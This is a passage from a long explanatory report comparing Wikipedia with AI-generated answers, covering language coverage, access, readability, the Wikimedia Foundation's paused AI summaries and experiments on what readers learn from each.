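The overviews saved people clicks, but people did not rate search any higher. One likely reason is that the saving was small. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 7.6 more visits to outside sites over the two weeks, or roughly one more every other day. Xu and colleagues' chatbot users saved seven minutes in a single sitting and rated the tool immediately afterward. The Google users rated two weeks of searching, and in more than half of those searches Google showed no overview to anyone, so a modest benefit could easily fail to show up in their average rating. The survey also could not show whether people found correct answers.

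Clicks are also a poor measure of inconvenience. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), of Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that someone who opens a page after reading an AI Overview may be making up for what the overview lacked, or may have become curious about something related. Someone who stops searching may be satisfied or may have given up, so Pew's figures on ended sessions do not show which tool people liked better.

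Users can also be more satisfied than their results justify, because they have no reason to rate an answer lower if they don't know it is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, chatbot users rated the information they got much higher than search users did (5.90 against 4.62), although most of the chatbot users had accepted a false date.

The tools people choose for themselves are another kind of evidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* summarizes a study of 2,041 Americans who began using chatbots in or shortly before 2023. For about five months they searched the web as much as ever. Then their searches fell, eventually by 21.7%, with the steepest drop in searches containing words like "how" and "why". Searches for a particular website held steady. The researchers think people spent those months learning which questions a chatbot handled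 well. People moved their questions to chatbots even though the early ones made many more errors than today's. This suggests that they valued the convenience, even if a satisfaction survey might not have shown it.

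## Who can reach the information, and in which languages?

The New Yorkers who chose events by chat and the Americans who searched Google with an extension installed could all read English and had a computer and an internet connection. Many people lack at least one of these. A chatbot that saves seven minutes does not help people who cannot open it or who can use it only in a language they read badly.

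### How unevenly Wikipedia covers languages

Wikipedia had 348 active language editions in December 2026. AI Overviews cover far fewer languages. Google said the feature was available in more than 40 when it expanded it in May 2025. A chatbot will try to reply in almost any written language, though its developer may have tested it in only a few dozen.

Readers use Wikipedia's language editions unequally. Pew Research Center found that English accounted for 49% of all page views between December 2015 and December 2025, followed by Japanese with 7%. Mandarin Chinese had 3%. Mandarin has the second most speakers of any language and Hindi the third, but their editions rank eighth and 25th in views.

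Part of the reason for Mandarin is that the authorities in mainland China block Wikipedia, and part of the reason for Hindi is that many Indians read it in English. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 20% for India's share of visitors to the English edition, which is higher than the United Kingdom's. Most Indians, however, do not read English.

The editions also differ in how many people look after them. These figures are for December 2026, and an active editor is an account holder who has made at least one edit in the past 30 days:

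| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,000 | 252,465 | 29 |
| Chinese | 1,569,000 | 12,952 | 121 |
| Hindi | 173,000 | 818 | 211 |
| Hausa (West Africa) | 122,000 | 273 | 448 |
| Welsh | 285,000 | 178 | 1,600 |
| Chechen | 875,000 | 86 | 10,200 |

Wales had about 540,000 Welsh speakers at its 2021 census, so the Welsh Wikipedia has roughly one article for every two of them. Hindi has around 600 million speakers, including those who learned it as a second language, and the Hindi Wikipedia has one article for every 3,500 of them.

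Article counts can overstate how much an edition offers readers. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, had 6.1 million articles in January 2025, more than any other except English. Most came from Lsjbot, a program that the linguist Sverker Johansson built to turn database entries into short articles, chiefly on species and places. Lsjbot also wrote in Swedish, and the Swedish edition grew from 0.3 million articles in 2010 to 1.9 million in 2015. A Cebuano reader may find an entry on an obscure beetle but little on the history of their own region. The number of people editing is a better guide to whether articles will be good and whether anyone will notice poor ones.

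### The same subject in different editions

Volunteers write most Wikipedia articles separately in each language, from the sources they know, so the English edition lacks some information that other editions contain. For instance, Wang and colleagues mention that only the Russian article on Tim Cook, who ran Apple for many years, connects him with the war between Russia and Ukraine.

Wikipedia links the versions of an article through a language menu, but the menu doesn't show that their contents differ. People the researchers interviewed before building anything said they rarely used the menu. One said that switching languages was "like starting over" because they did not know where to look afterward.

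WikiGap is a browser extension that adds facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions of Wikipedia to the English page. It relies on InfoGap, an earlier system that uses an LLM to break both versions of an article into single facts. For each fact in the foreign article, InfoGap finds the three English facts closest in meaning. The LLM then judges whether a reader could infer the foreign fact from any of those three, and if not, InfoGap marks it as missing from the English article. WikiGap underlines the closest English sentence and shows the missing fact beside it, translated into English, with a link to the original sentence.

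The researchers tried it on five dishes from outside the English-speaking world. The number of facts missing from the English article ranged from 32 for injera, the Ethiopian flatbread, to 147 for Wiener schnitzel, counting a fact twice if two other editions had it. The Chinese article on Philippine adobo alone had 84 facts that the English one lacked.

A detail missing from one language edition is not always a loss to its readers. One of the paper's examples comes from the French article on Peking duck, which says the dish became a favorite of the Empress Cixi in the 18th century. Cixi was born in 1835, so the century is wrong. A tool that compares editions can show that they differ, but it cannot determine whether English editors overlooked a detail or had good reason to leave it out.

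Twenty-one people tested the WikiGap extension, eight of them students from the course in which the project began. All normally used the English edition of Wikipedia. Each took two open-book quizzes of ten multiple-choice questions, each quiz about a different dish. They used WikiGap for one quiz, and Wikipedia's ordinary language menu and the browser's automatic translation for the other. They got 91% of the answers right in an average of 12.4 minutes with WikiGap, compared with 73% in 20.8 minutes without it. They rated WikiGap 82.5 out of 100 for usability and the ordinary menu 48.2.

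The comparison favored WikiGap because the researchers wrote the quiz from facts the tool displayed, and they acknowledge that it would probably save less time in real use. The result for the ordinary menu may matter more to most readers. With only browser translation, people could find most of the facts in languages they did not read, but it was slow, and several said they would never have thought to look. One had always assumed that the other editions contained whatever the English one did.

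### Asking a chatbot in a smaller language

After seeing what the English articles lacked, one participant planned to rely more on LLM tools "that have all the information in one place." Wang and colleagues point out that this is not entirely true, citing other research that found multilingual models often fail to retrieve in one language a fact they learned in another.

The way models learn makes this failure likely. If a fact appears only in Russian text, training makes the right Russian words more probable after a Russian question, but not necessarily the right English words after an English one. Facts often carry over, especially when the languages share names and the training text includes many translations between them. Still, a model may answer correctly in one language and guess in another, and a reader who asks in only one language has no way to see this.

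An AI answer based on search results depends less on the model's memory. But if a Hausa speaker asks about tax law and the system searches only in Hausa, it may find little. If it searches in English and replies in Hausa, the speaker gets far more information but may not be able to read the linked sources.

The amount of training text in a language also affects how well a model interprets questions in it. Roughly half of the web is in English and well under 1% is in Hindi. Text in writing systems that are rare in the training data also takes more computation to process, because the software that splits text into tokens breaks unfamiliar words into many small pieces. A sentence can take several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, so a free user may reach a usage limit sooner.

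The gap between AI models' understanding of English and of other languages has narrowed quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's scores on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, machine-translated from English into other languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly in English and 62.0% in Telugu, a language of southern India with more than 80 million speakers. In August 2025, on a professionally translated version, GPT-5 scored about 90% in Hindi and about 80% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbors. Models have improved since. But the exam was written for English speakers and has four options per question, so it tests whether a model understands the question, not whether it can write a clear explanation in Yoruba or what it knows about Yoruba history.

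A chatbot probably gives Hindi speakers access to more information than the Hindi Wikipedia, since it can answer in Hindi about subjects that the edition's 173,000 articles don't cover. Browser translation gives them similar access by letting them read the English Wikipedia in Hindi, with the citations in place. Wikipedia and the models are both weak in languages with very little text online, often because of that shortage.

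### Abstract Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation has its own plan for filling the gaps, which does not depend on LLMs. Abstract Wikipedia stores an article as language-independent structures, which programs turn into sentences in each language. Denny Vrandečić, who co-founded Wikidata, the Foundation's public database of facts, proposed an early version in 2013. The Foundation's board approved the project in 2020.

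Take the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany." It would come about like this:

1. An editor chooses a sentence pattern, "X is the capital of Y", and fills it with Wikidata's identifiers for Berlin (Q64) and Germany (Q183). These are the same in every language.
2. For each language, a volunteer writes a small program, which the project calls a function, for that pattern. The German function looks up "Deutschland" and must put it in the genitive case, "Deutschlands". The English one adds "of" instead.
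3. When someone opens the article, the software runs the functions for that reader's language, sentence by sentence.

If an editor corrects the structure, the correction reaches every language at once. The functions insert only what the structure and the database contain, so they can repeat an editor's mistake but cannot hallucinate as an LLM can. However, writing them takes a lot of work. If articles needed 100 sentence patterns and each of 300 languages needed its own function for every pattern, volunteers would have to write 30,000 functions. Related languages might share some of them, but the languages that most need the articles have the fewest volunteers to write functions.

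The project description in the MacArthur Foundation's *The Wikimedia Foundation* gives the example of a contributor who writes an article in Urdu, which someone elsewhere can then read and add to in another language. It promises every language edition "a strong base of articles" within a short time.

Progress has been slower than planned. The Foundation expected the first articles in 2023, the year it opened Wikifunctions, the site where volunteers write the functions. Wikimedia later scheduled the launch for January to March 2026, in an "initial, local-only form", and a public preview opened in March. Wikimedia counted 500 content pages on April 6 and 1,000 on April 10. In May, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026), the project's team named five editions that might test the articles on their own sites: Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani (a language of Ghana), Arabic and Indonesian. For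 the year to June 2027, the Foundation wants at least one proof-of-concept article that three pilot Wikipedias can display, as Datta explains in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*.

Editors disagree about whether even that is wise. In July 2026, some opened a discussion about whether to pause the rollout, close the project, or ask the Foundation to be more open about it (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union*, 2026). One worry is that weak articles will enter small editions. The Foundation replied that it was confident in its method and that quality would improve.

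On Wikifunctions' *Project chat*, the site's public discussion page, a contributor objected that the preview was only four months old and had already shown that the technology works. The critic who had announced the discussion answered, "If it is too early to evaluate, it is too early to ship." Others agreed that few functions yet worked in languages other than English. Amir Aharoni, a longtime translator of Wikimedia software, wrote that he rarely got a complete text when he switched an abstract article to German or French. Vrandečić replied that he had watched people at the movement's annual conference write and edit articles in Japanese, French and Tyap, a language of central Nigeria, but he conceded that the Tyap editor could manage only because he also spoke English. In 2026, the project had shown that its method could produce sentences but had not yet given speakers of small languages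 much to read.

### Machine translation in small editions

Machine translation is a much faster way to fill a Wikipedia edition, but it has seriously damaged a few small ones. The clearest case is Greenlandic, which has roughly 57,000 speakers. Kenneth Wehr, who ran that edition, found that people who did not know Greenlandic had written most of it, many by pasting in machine translations that made little sense. He asked Wikimedia's language committee to close the edition, and in 2025 it agreed.

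Bad text in a small edition can also spread beyond it. For some languages, Wikipedia makes up a large part of the text online, so developers train translation software and LLMs on it. A model trained on broken Greenlandic produces more of it, which someone may then paste into another article. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't measure how strong this feedback loop is.

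Machine translation causes problems in large editions too, but editors there catch them. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, paid editors in poorer countries a stipend of a little under $400 and encouraged them to translate articles into English with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. Editors of the English edition began to find faulty translations among these articles, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*. The English edition has about 250,000 active editors who can check for such errors, compared with 86 in the Chechen edition.

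A machine draft can help a fluent speaker, who may finish an article in half the time by correcting it. The Foundation's translation tool works this way and limits how much of the draft an editor may leave unchanged. Uncorrected drafts can do harm, but so can people working without a machine. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written many thousands of articles in the Scots edition, largely by swapping in words from a dictionary. As with uncorrected machine drafts, too few fluent speakers were reading the edition to stop the damage early.

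### Price, accounts, connection and devices

All of Wikipedia is free to read, without advertising or an account. Companies also offer AI answers for free, but with more limits. AI Overviews need no account. Chatbots usually have a free version with a cap on use, and companies reserve their strongest models, or more use of them, for subscribers, who commonly pay about $20 a month. That is a small sum for an American office worker, but most people in Nigeria cannot afford it.

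AI answers now probably reach more people online than Wikipedia does, mainly through Google's AI Overviews. Google says AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users, more than two fifths of the roughly 6 billion people online.

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimates that another 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Wikipedia has a clear advantage in reaching them because its license allows anyone to copy it. Kiwix, a free program, stores the complete English edition with pictures in a little over 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Schools without internet can put a copy on a small computer that nearby phones reach by Wi-Fi. A copy goes out of date, but it keeps the text and references that the website had on the day it was copied.

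People can also run an LLM offline. Several companies release small models that take up a few gigabytes and work on a good laptop or a recent phone. These models answer from their training, without links, and store fewer facts than large ones. They also need better hardware than Kiwix does. A model that looks things up in an offline copy of Wikipedia would combine the strengths of both, but someone has to set it up.

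Text uses little data, whether it comes from Wikipedia or an AI service, which helps people whose connections are slow or charged by the megabyte. From 2012 to 2018 the Wikimedia Foundation had agreements with mobile operators, under the name Wikipedia Zero, that let customers read Wikipedia without data charges. By the Foundation's count, more than 800 million people in 72 countries could have used the program, though many of them probably never heard of it. The Foundation ended it partly because interest had fallen. In December 2024 OpenAI opened an American telephone number that let people talk to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a month without a computer or smartphone, even from a landline.

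### Blind readers and spoken answers

Page views and user totals do not record whether a person can see, so they cannot show whether Wikipedia or AI-generated answers reach more blind and low-vision people. The two are easier to compare by their features. Blind people generally use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text of a page or sends it to a braille display. Wikipedia works fairly well with these programs because its articles are mostly text under marked headings, and a listener can jump from one heading to the next. But a screen reader can convey a picture only if an editor has written a description, and many pictures have none. Large tables are also tedious to hear cell by cell.

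A chatbot's short reply takes less time to hear than a full article, and the listener can ask for one detail without sitting through the rest. Many chatbots can also describe a user's pictures, which an encyclopedia cannot do. In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added descriptions from GPT-4, so users could photograph a label or a chart and ask about it. But a person who cannot see the photograph cannot check the description against it, and checking the links in an answer takes much longer by ear than by eye.

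Speech also matters to the more than 700 million adults who cannot read. Volunteers have recorded a small fraction of Wikipedia's articles, and the recordings do not change when editors revise the text. Voice assistants have long read out passages from Wikipedia, and their use can distort its page-view counts. Pew Research Center dropped the article on Cleopatra from its list of the most viewed pages because Google's assistant had used it as a sample request, which inflated the count.

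Chatbots can now hold spoken conversations, which may matter most to people who cannot read. This works only in languages for which developers have enough recorded speech, and many small languages have even less recorded speech than text. Spoken answers also tend to leave out their sources, since few people want to hear web addresses read aloud.

### Government blocking

The authorities in mainland China have blocked every edition of Wikipedia since April 2019. People there can use Baidu Baike, a similar site that operates under Chinese censorship. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in 2017 after the Wikimedia Foundation refused to remove passages about the Turkish state's links with militants in Syria, and lifted the block in January 2020.

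Wikipedia has encrypted all its traffic since 2015, so a censor can see that someone is visiting the site but not which article they are reading. A government that objects to one article therefore has to block a whole edition or leave the article accessible. Governments can also target editors, and some volunteers have ended up in penal colonies, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

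AI services are also unavailable in many places, often because the company chooses not to offer them. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, Russia or Iran. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) describes a study that compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia and treated speakers of six of the languages as lacking access to ChatGPT. It also notes that speakers of languages outside Europe and East Asia depend heavily on Wikipedia for free information. Wikipedia remained open in Russia in 2025 despite repeated fines and threats, so it reached people there whom ChatGPT did not.

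Wikipedia is blocked in mainland China, but hundreds of millions of people there use Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao, which must follow the government's rules on content. A reader in Shanghai who cannot open Wikipedia knows that something is being withheld. A chatbot, however, can refuse one question and answer the next, or leave an event out of an otherwise good reply, and a reader who has never heard of the event will not notice the omission.

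## Which text is easier to read?

Someone who can open an article in their own language may still find it too hard to follow. Readability is how hard a text is to read, and researchers usually estimate it from features that a computer can count. The best-known measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues worked out for the US Navy in 1975 from an earlier test by Rudolf Flesch. It converts the length of sentences and words into a year of American schooling:

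*grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59*

For a text that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word, the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula gives 7.8 + 20.06 − 15.59, or about 12.3, which is the last year of high school. For a text that averages 12 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, it gives 6.8, which a 12-year-old should manage. Slightly more than half of the drop comes from the shorter sentences and the rest from the shorter words.

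### What the formula misses

"A group is a set with a rule that joins two of its members" has 14 words and 15 syllables, which gives it a readability score of grade 2.5. A university algebra course begins its definition of a group in roughly this way, and a second-grader would not understand it. The score stays the same if the words are shuffled into nonsense. "Grandmother" counts as a harder word than "quark" because it has more syllables.

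Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, note that readability formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid ignore context and may handle technical vocabulary badly. They also found that changes in a text's Flesch-Kincaid score only loosely match people's ratings of its difficulty. Some other formulas are meant to handle vocabulary better. Dale-Chall, for instance, counts the words missing from a list of familiar ones, so it would count "quark" but not "group" in its mathematical sense. The formulas work best for comparing large batches of similar text, and their scores for a single passage can easily mislead.

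### How hard Wikipedia is, and what Simple English offers

Readability formulas rate most of the English Wikipedia as hard. In 2012 a Dutch team led by Teun Lucassen applied Flesch's original test to every article in the edition, and 75% fell short of the level the team wanted for general readers. The Wikimedia Foundation has said that most American readers are comfortable at grade 5 and that most Wikipedia articles require grade 9 or higher. An editor's quotation of that sentence, in the forum post *Wikimedia Foundation's plans to introduce AI-generated article summaries to Wikipedia*, has a "citation needed" mark after the claim about readers. The doubt is fair, since adult literacy surveys score people on tasks and any conversion into grades is rough. But Guidroz and colleagues cite a similar figure, that over half of American adults read below a sixth-grade level. Even if these figures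 considerably understate how well adults read, many people would still struggle with many articles.

Simple English Wikipedia is a separate edition, opened in 2001, whose volunteer editors use common words and short sentences for children, learners of English and people who find reading difficult. It has more than a quarter of a million articles, a small fraction of the number in the main English edition. Coverage is thin even for prominent subjects. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, collected 6,690 Featured Articles, which editors have judged to be among the encyclopedia's best, but only 2,029 Simple English counterparts. Lucassen's team found the simple edition easier to read than the main one but still too hard for its intended readers.

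Readers may not know that Simple English Wikipedia exists. Wikipedia lists it in the language menu, which the people interviewed for WikiGap rarely used. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's project page *Simple Article Summaries*, simplified encyclopedias have had "very limited success". They exist in only a few languages (Basque has one for children, Txikipedia), and editors have to rewrite what they have already written, which many find tedious.

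### Google's simplification trial

An LLM can do that rewriting in seconds, and Guidroz and colleagues at Google tested whether it helps. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2024, and refined its instructions in an automated loop. One model rated how readable each rewrite was. Another split the original into separate claims and checked the rewrite for each one, deducting points for anything missing, distorted or invented. A third revised the instructions to improve the score. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the gains had leveled off.

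They then recruited 4,563 people and excluded anyone with a background in the subject they would be reading about. The 31 texts were short excerpts from sources such as medical papers, leases, tax guidance and English literature. They covered six subjects, and each person read excerpts from one. People were randomly assigned to see the original, the simplified version or both, and either to keep the text on screen during the questions or not. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

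With the text on screen, people who read the original got 44.3% of the answers right and people who read the simplified version got 48.2%. The gain of 3.9 percentage points amounts to about one more correct answer in every 26 questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 6.3 points. When people had to answer from memory, scores dropped by up to about 9 points, but a gain of about 4 points remained. The subjects differed a great deal:

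| Subject | Texts | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers from PubMed | 5 | 14.6 |
| Finance | 7 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 3.8 |
| Law | 5 | 3.5 |
| Biology | 4 | No clear gain |
| Literature and philosophy | 6 | No clear gain |
| All | 31 | 3.9 |

Without the biomedical papers, the average gain would be only about 2 points. Those papers were the hardest, and the rewrites tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original texts answered correctly.

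The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a passage on a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original has 90 words and scores about grade 19 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The rewrite has 115 words because it briefly explains emphysema and fibrosis, but it scores about grade 10. It also contains a mistake that a reader of the rewrite alone could not detect. The original describes the disease as "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, while the rewrite says that it is "becoming more common".

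People also found the simplified texts easier, rating the ease of answering 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale and their confidence in their answers 0.24 points higher. These ratings rose in some subjects where the scores barely changed, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

The trial was large and randomized, and it measured what people understood, so it is better evidence than any readability formula. But the participants were survey takers with a reason to hurry, not people who wanted to know about a disease. The excerpts were short because people in pilot tests searched long texts for the answer instead of reading them. The trial therefore doesn't show how much simplification helps someone reading a whole Wikipedia article, where finding the right passage is part of the difficulty.

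### What models write when nobody asks for simplicity

Huang and colleagues gave models a much vaguer instruction, only "Revise the following sentences". To estimate how LLMs might change Wikipedia's style, they had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash revise Featured Articles and their Simple English versions. The results scored as harder to read on all six readability formulas. The models wrote longer sentences with more clauses and replaced short words with longer ones. They also used the passive voice less, a change that editors often recommend for clarity but that none of the six formulas measures.

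Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, found something similar in very short summaries of biomedical papers. They collected more than 35,000 notes, each about a sentence long, that researchers had written in review articles to explain why a cited paper matters. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, then summarized the same papers from their abstracts, with five of the human summaries as examples and the length of the human version as a target. The human summaries averaged a reading grade of 15.3 and the abstracts 16.2. The models' averages ranged from 18.1 to 23.8, so their summaries were harder to read than the abstracts.

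Part of that gap comes from a malfunction in Qwen3, which sometimes ran far too long and averaged 153 words, compared with the researchers' 25. But Gemma 3 stayed close to the target length and still averaged grade 19.2. Its longer sentences account for about 2.4 grades of the difference from the human summaries, and its longer words for the other 1.6. Lyu and Ke suspect that models rely on specialist jargon, while researchers choose plainer words for readers outside their field. Consistent with this, 46% of the words in the human summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models.

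These findings are compatible with Google's. Gemini 1.5 Flash made hard texts easier for Guidroz and colleagues but made Wikipedia's text harder for Huang and colleagues, mainly because the instructions differed. Guidroz and colleagues told it to simplify, using instructions tuned over hundreds of rounds, and it explained terms and broke up sentences. When Huang and colleagues told it to revise, it made the prose sound more formal. The studies also used different measures, since Google tested readers and the other two applied formulas, but this matters less because Google's rewrites would often score as easier on the formulas too, as the lung passage does.

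None of these researchers scored the replies that chatbots give to people's questions. Developers train those replies to be helpful in conversation, so they may well be plainer than a "revised" encyclopedia article. Newer models may also write differently from the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. AI text can be long, though. Articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, tend to be longer than Wikipedia's.

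A chatbot's clearest advantage is that readers can ask for a simpler version, while the editors of a Wikipedia article have to write one text for both a medical student and a twelve-year-old. But the people who need the simpler version have to realize they can ask for it, and they are unlikely to notice an error like the one about the lung disease.

### Wikipedia's Simple Article Summaries

In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation tried to bring this kind of simplification to Wikipedia. Its research had found that readers wanted a quick overview of an article in language they could understand. The Foundation planned to have Aya, an open-weight LLM from Cohere, write a short, plain summary that would sit at the top of the article, hidden until the reader opened it. Each summary had a yellow "unverified" label, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia Pulls Plug on AI Summaries After Editors Revolt*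 (2025). The label was to change to "verified" once editors had a way to check the summaries.

In October 2024 the Foundation showed eight people a summary of the introduction to the article on dopamine. They found it useful and trusted it highly. For two weeks that December, people who had installed a browser extension could open summaries on some pages, and did so on 8% of the page views where one was available. Of the 101 who answered a question about whether the summaries were useful, 75% said yes. The extension's users had volunteered to try new features, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary readers.

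The next step was a two-week trial in June 2025, which a small share of readers on the mobile site could opt in to. The Foundation wanted to see whether more than 4% of them would open the summaries and whether the feature would reduce the time they spent on the site or the number of pages they read. It did not plan to measure whether the summaries helped them understand the subject better.

Editors learned of the trial at the start of June, and most were appalled. Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* quotes replies such as "Yuck" and "Absolutely not." Within days the Foundation announced it would "pause the launch of the experiment" to discuss it with editors. That wording suggests the mobile trial never began, although some press reports described it as already running.

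Some critics of the trial agreed with its supporters that many technical articles are too hard to read. An editor called Femke wrote that far too many were "way too difficult" for their intended readers, and that this was one reason people preferred ChatGPT. Readers who give up also never become editors. In Wikipedia's review process, editors nominate an article for "good" or "featured" status and others criticize it until it passes. Femke's impression was that this usually makes articles harder to read. She would have preferred volunteers to fix the articles, but was willing to try AI summaries with good safeguards as a second-best solution.

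The trial was also modest. It was brief and optional, and readers would have seen a summary only if they opened it. Readers who find an article too difficult can already paste it into a chatbot and get a simplified version that no editor will see. A summary on Wikipedia would at least appear directly above the text it condensed, labeled to show its status. Google's trial, published the same year, suggests that a model given good instructions can make difficult text easier to understand, especially on medical subjects like dopamine.

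The opponents' main argument was about trust. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation as a serious source, and who described Wikipedia's "sober boringness" as an asset. The summaries would have put text that no editor had checked above text that editors had argued over for years. An "unverified" label leaves the checking to the reader, and the people who most need a simple summary are the least able to check it against the article. The Foundation took the eight testers' high trust in a machine-written summary as good news, but that trust could equally be a reason to worry.

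Editors also objected to the summaries themselves. One, CMD, thought that an example did not simply condense the article and might contain material from elsewhere. Femke had seen the same fault in AI summaries on Wikiwand, a site that republishes Wikipedia's articles, and wanted editors to approve every summary before readers saw it. At five minutes each, checking one for every article in the English edition would take about 600,000 hours, and editors would have to check again whenever an article changed. Limiting the summaries to the most difficult articles would cut the total, but checking those takes an expert.

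Others asked why Wikipedia needed the feature, since an article's opening paragraphs are supposed to summarize it. They pointed out that the usability test had only eight participants, most of whom did not speak English as a first language. They complained that the Foundation's survey of editors covered how to present and moderate the summaries but gave them no way to say that the summaries shouldn't exist. An editor called berchanhimez thought it unacceptable to hear about the plan only a week or two before the test.

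The Wikimedia Foundation had already started to study the risk that worried editors most. *Simple summaries on Mobile and Desktop Web*, a Foundation work ticket from early 2025, describes a survey in which paid participants rated their trust in Wikipedia before and after seeing articles with good summaries, bad summaries or none. The team finished a report but kept it internal. Its findings could have shown how much a poor summary damages trust, which neither side of the June argument could demonstrate.

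The dispute changed how the Foundation tests new features. In August 2025 it adopted recommendations on communication and experiments from an advisory council of staff, board members and volunteers. In *Reader Experiments*, the Foundation concedes that it used to ask for feedback "too late in the process" and promises to consult editors before any experiment starts. Tests on the English edition now focus on 0.1% of logged-out readers, and the Foundation treats stopping an experiment as a normal result. Its design guide, *Machine assistance*, puts machine-generated summaries in the group that needs the fullest disclosure, including an early notice, a disclaimer and a way for readers to give feedback.

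Editors of the English Wikipedia tightened their rules in March 2026, banning the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article text, except for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. Three months later, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models hallucinated less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

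## Do people learn more from an article or from an AI answer?

The Wikimedia Foundation did not plan to measure whether its simple summaries helped anyone understand dopamine, but researchers at Yale and Rutgers had by then run an experiment that comes close to testing this. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from spring 2024 in which people read either a short AI summary or a short human-written text, then answered factual questions about it. Those who read the AI summary did better. Other researchers have compared chatbots with web search, and several of their results favor web search.

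### Two short texts about the same event

In the first trial, 193 American participants read about the Seattle general strike in either a blog post from a University of Washington labor history project or a ChatGPT summary of about 500 words. Those who read the summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on the questions.

This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had ChatGPT write five questions from the blog post, then included those questions and their answers in the prompt for the summary, so that both texts would contain the tested facts. ChatGPT therefore had the test questions and answers when it wrote its text, unlike the historians. Karell and colleagues concede that this may be a best case for AI.

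The second trial was preregistered, and it was larger and fairer than the first. About 1,900 people, who roughly matched the American population in age, income and politics, read about the strike and about the Third World Liberation Front, a student coalition whose protests, which began around San Francisco in 1968, led many universities to create ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's text on both events, cut to the length of the AI summaries. Three groups read ChatGPT summaries: one from an ordinary request, one with a conservative slant and one with a liberal slant. This time ChatGPT wrote the summaries before the questions were written. Readers of the AI text again scored 0.48 SD higher than readers of Wikipedia.

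If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.48 standard deviations means that about 68% of the people who read the AI text scored higher than the average Wikipedia reader. Still, the gain is probably less than one extra correct answer, since there were three questions on each event and scores on a six-question quiz typically have a standard deviation of about one and a half questions.

Telling half of the participants beforehand whether the text came from an AI or from people made no significant difference to the gain. Readers of the slanted summaries also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers, and those with the conservative version did slightly better than the rest. The quiz covered only facts that every version contained, so it could not measure whether slant affected what readers thought of the strikers. Gains were similar across levels of education, income and digital skill. Black participants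 were the only group without a clear gain, but there were only 115 of them in that comparison and their estimate was still positive.

Karell and colleagues did not test why the AI text worked better, but they note that its sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's and that it scored as easier to read on two readability formulas. Google's simplification trial found that plainer text helps, though by only about four percentage points.

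The study's design limits how far the result applies to Wikipedia. Participants did not read a Wikipedia article as it appears on the site, with headings, pictures and several thousand words. The two texts were the same length, and neither group had to find the right passage. Cutting an article to a few hundred words may also leave it choppier than a text written to that length, although the researchers say they edited lightly and kept the core information.

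The questions may also have favored the AI summaries. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the four versions of each text, three of which it had also written, and the researchers picked the final set. Only facts found in all four versions were eligible, so readers got no credit for remembering details that appeared only in the Wikipedia text. Such details are a large part of what an article offers. In the AI summaries' favor, the answers were spread through the text rather than bunched at the top.

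Finally, participants took the quiz immediately after reading. The trial shows that people can pick up more of the main facts from a short AI summary than from a shortened article of the same length. It does not show how much participants remembered a week later, or whether they could explain why the strike ended.

### Advice for a friend

The best-known evidence against AI answers comes from two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. In Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), 10,462 people took part in seven experiments, online and in the laboratory. Most of these experiments followed the same steps:

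1. The researchers gave each person a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden or lead a healthier life.
2. They randomly assigned the person to learn about it from an LLM such as ChatGPT or from a standard Google search. People could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked.
3. The person wrote advice on the topic for a friend, based on what they had learned.
4. The person rated how much they had learned and how much effort they had put into the advice.

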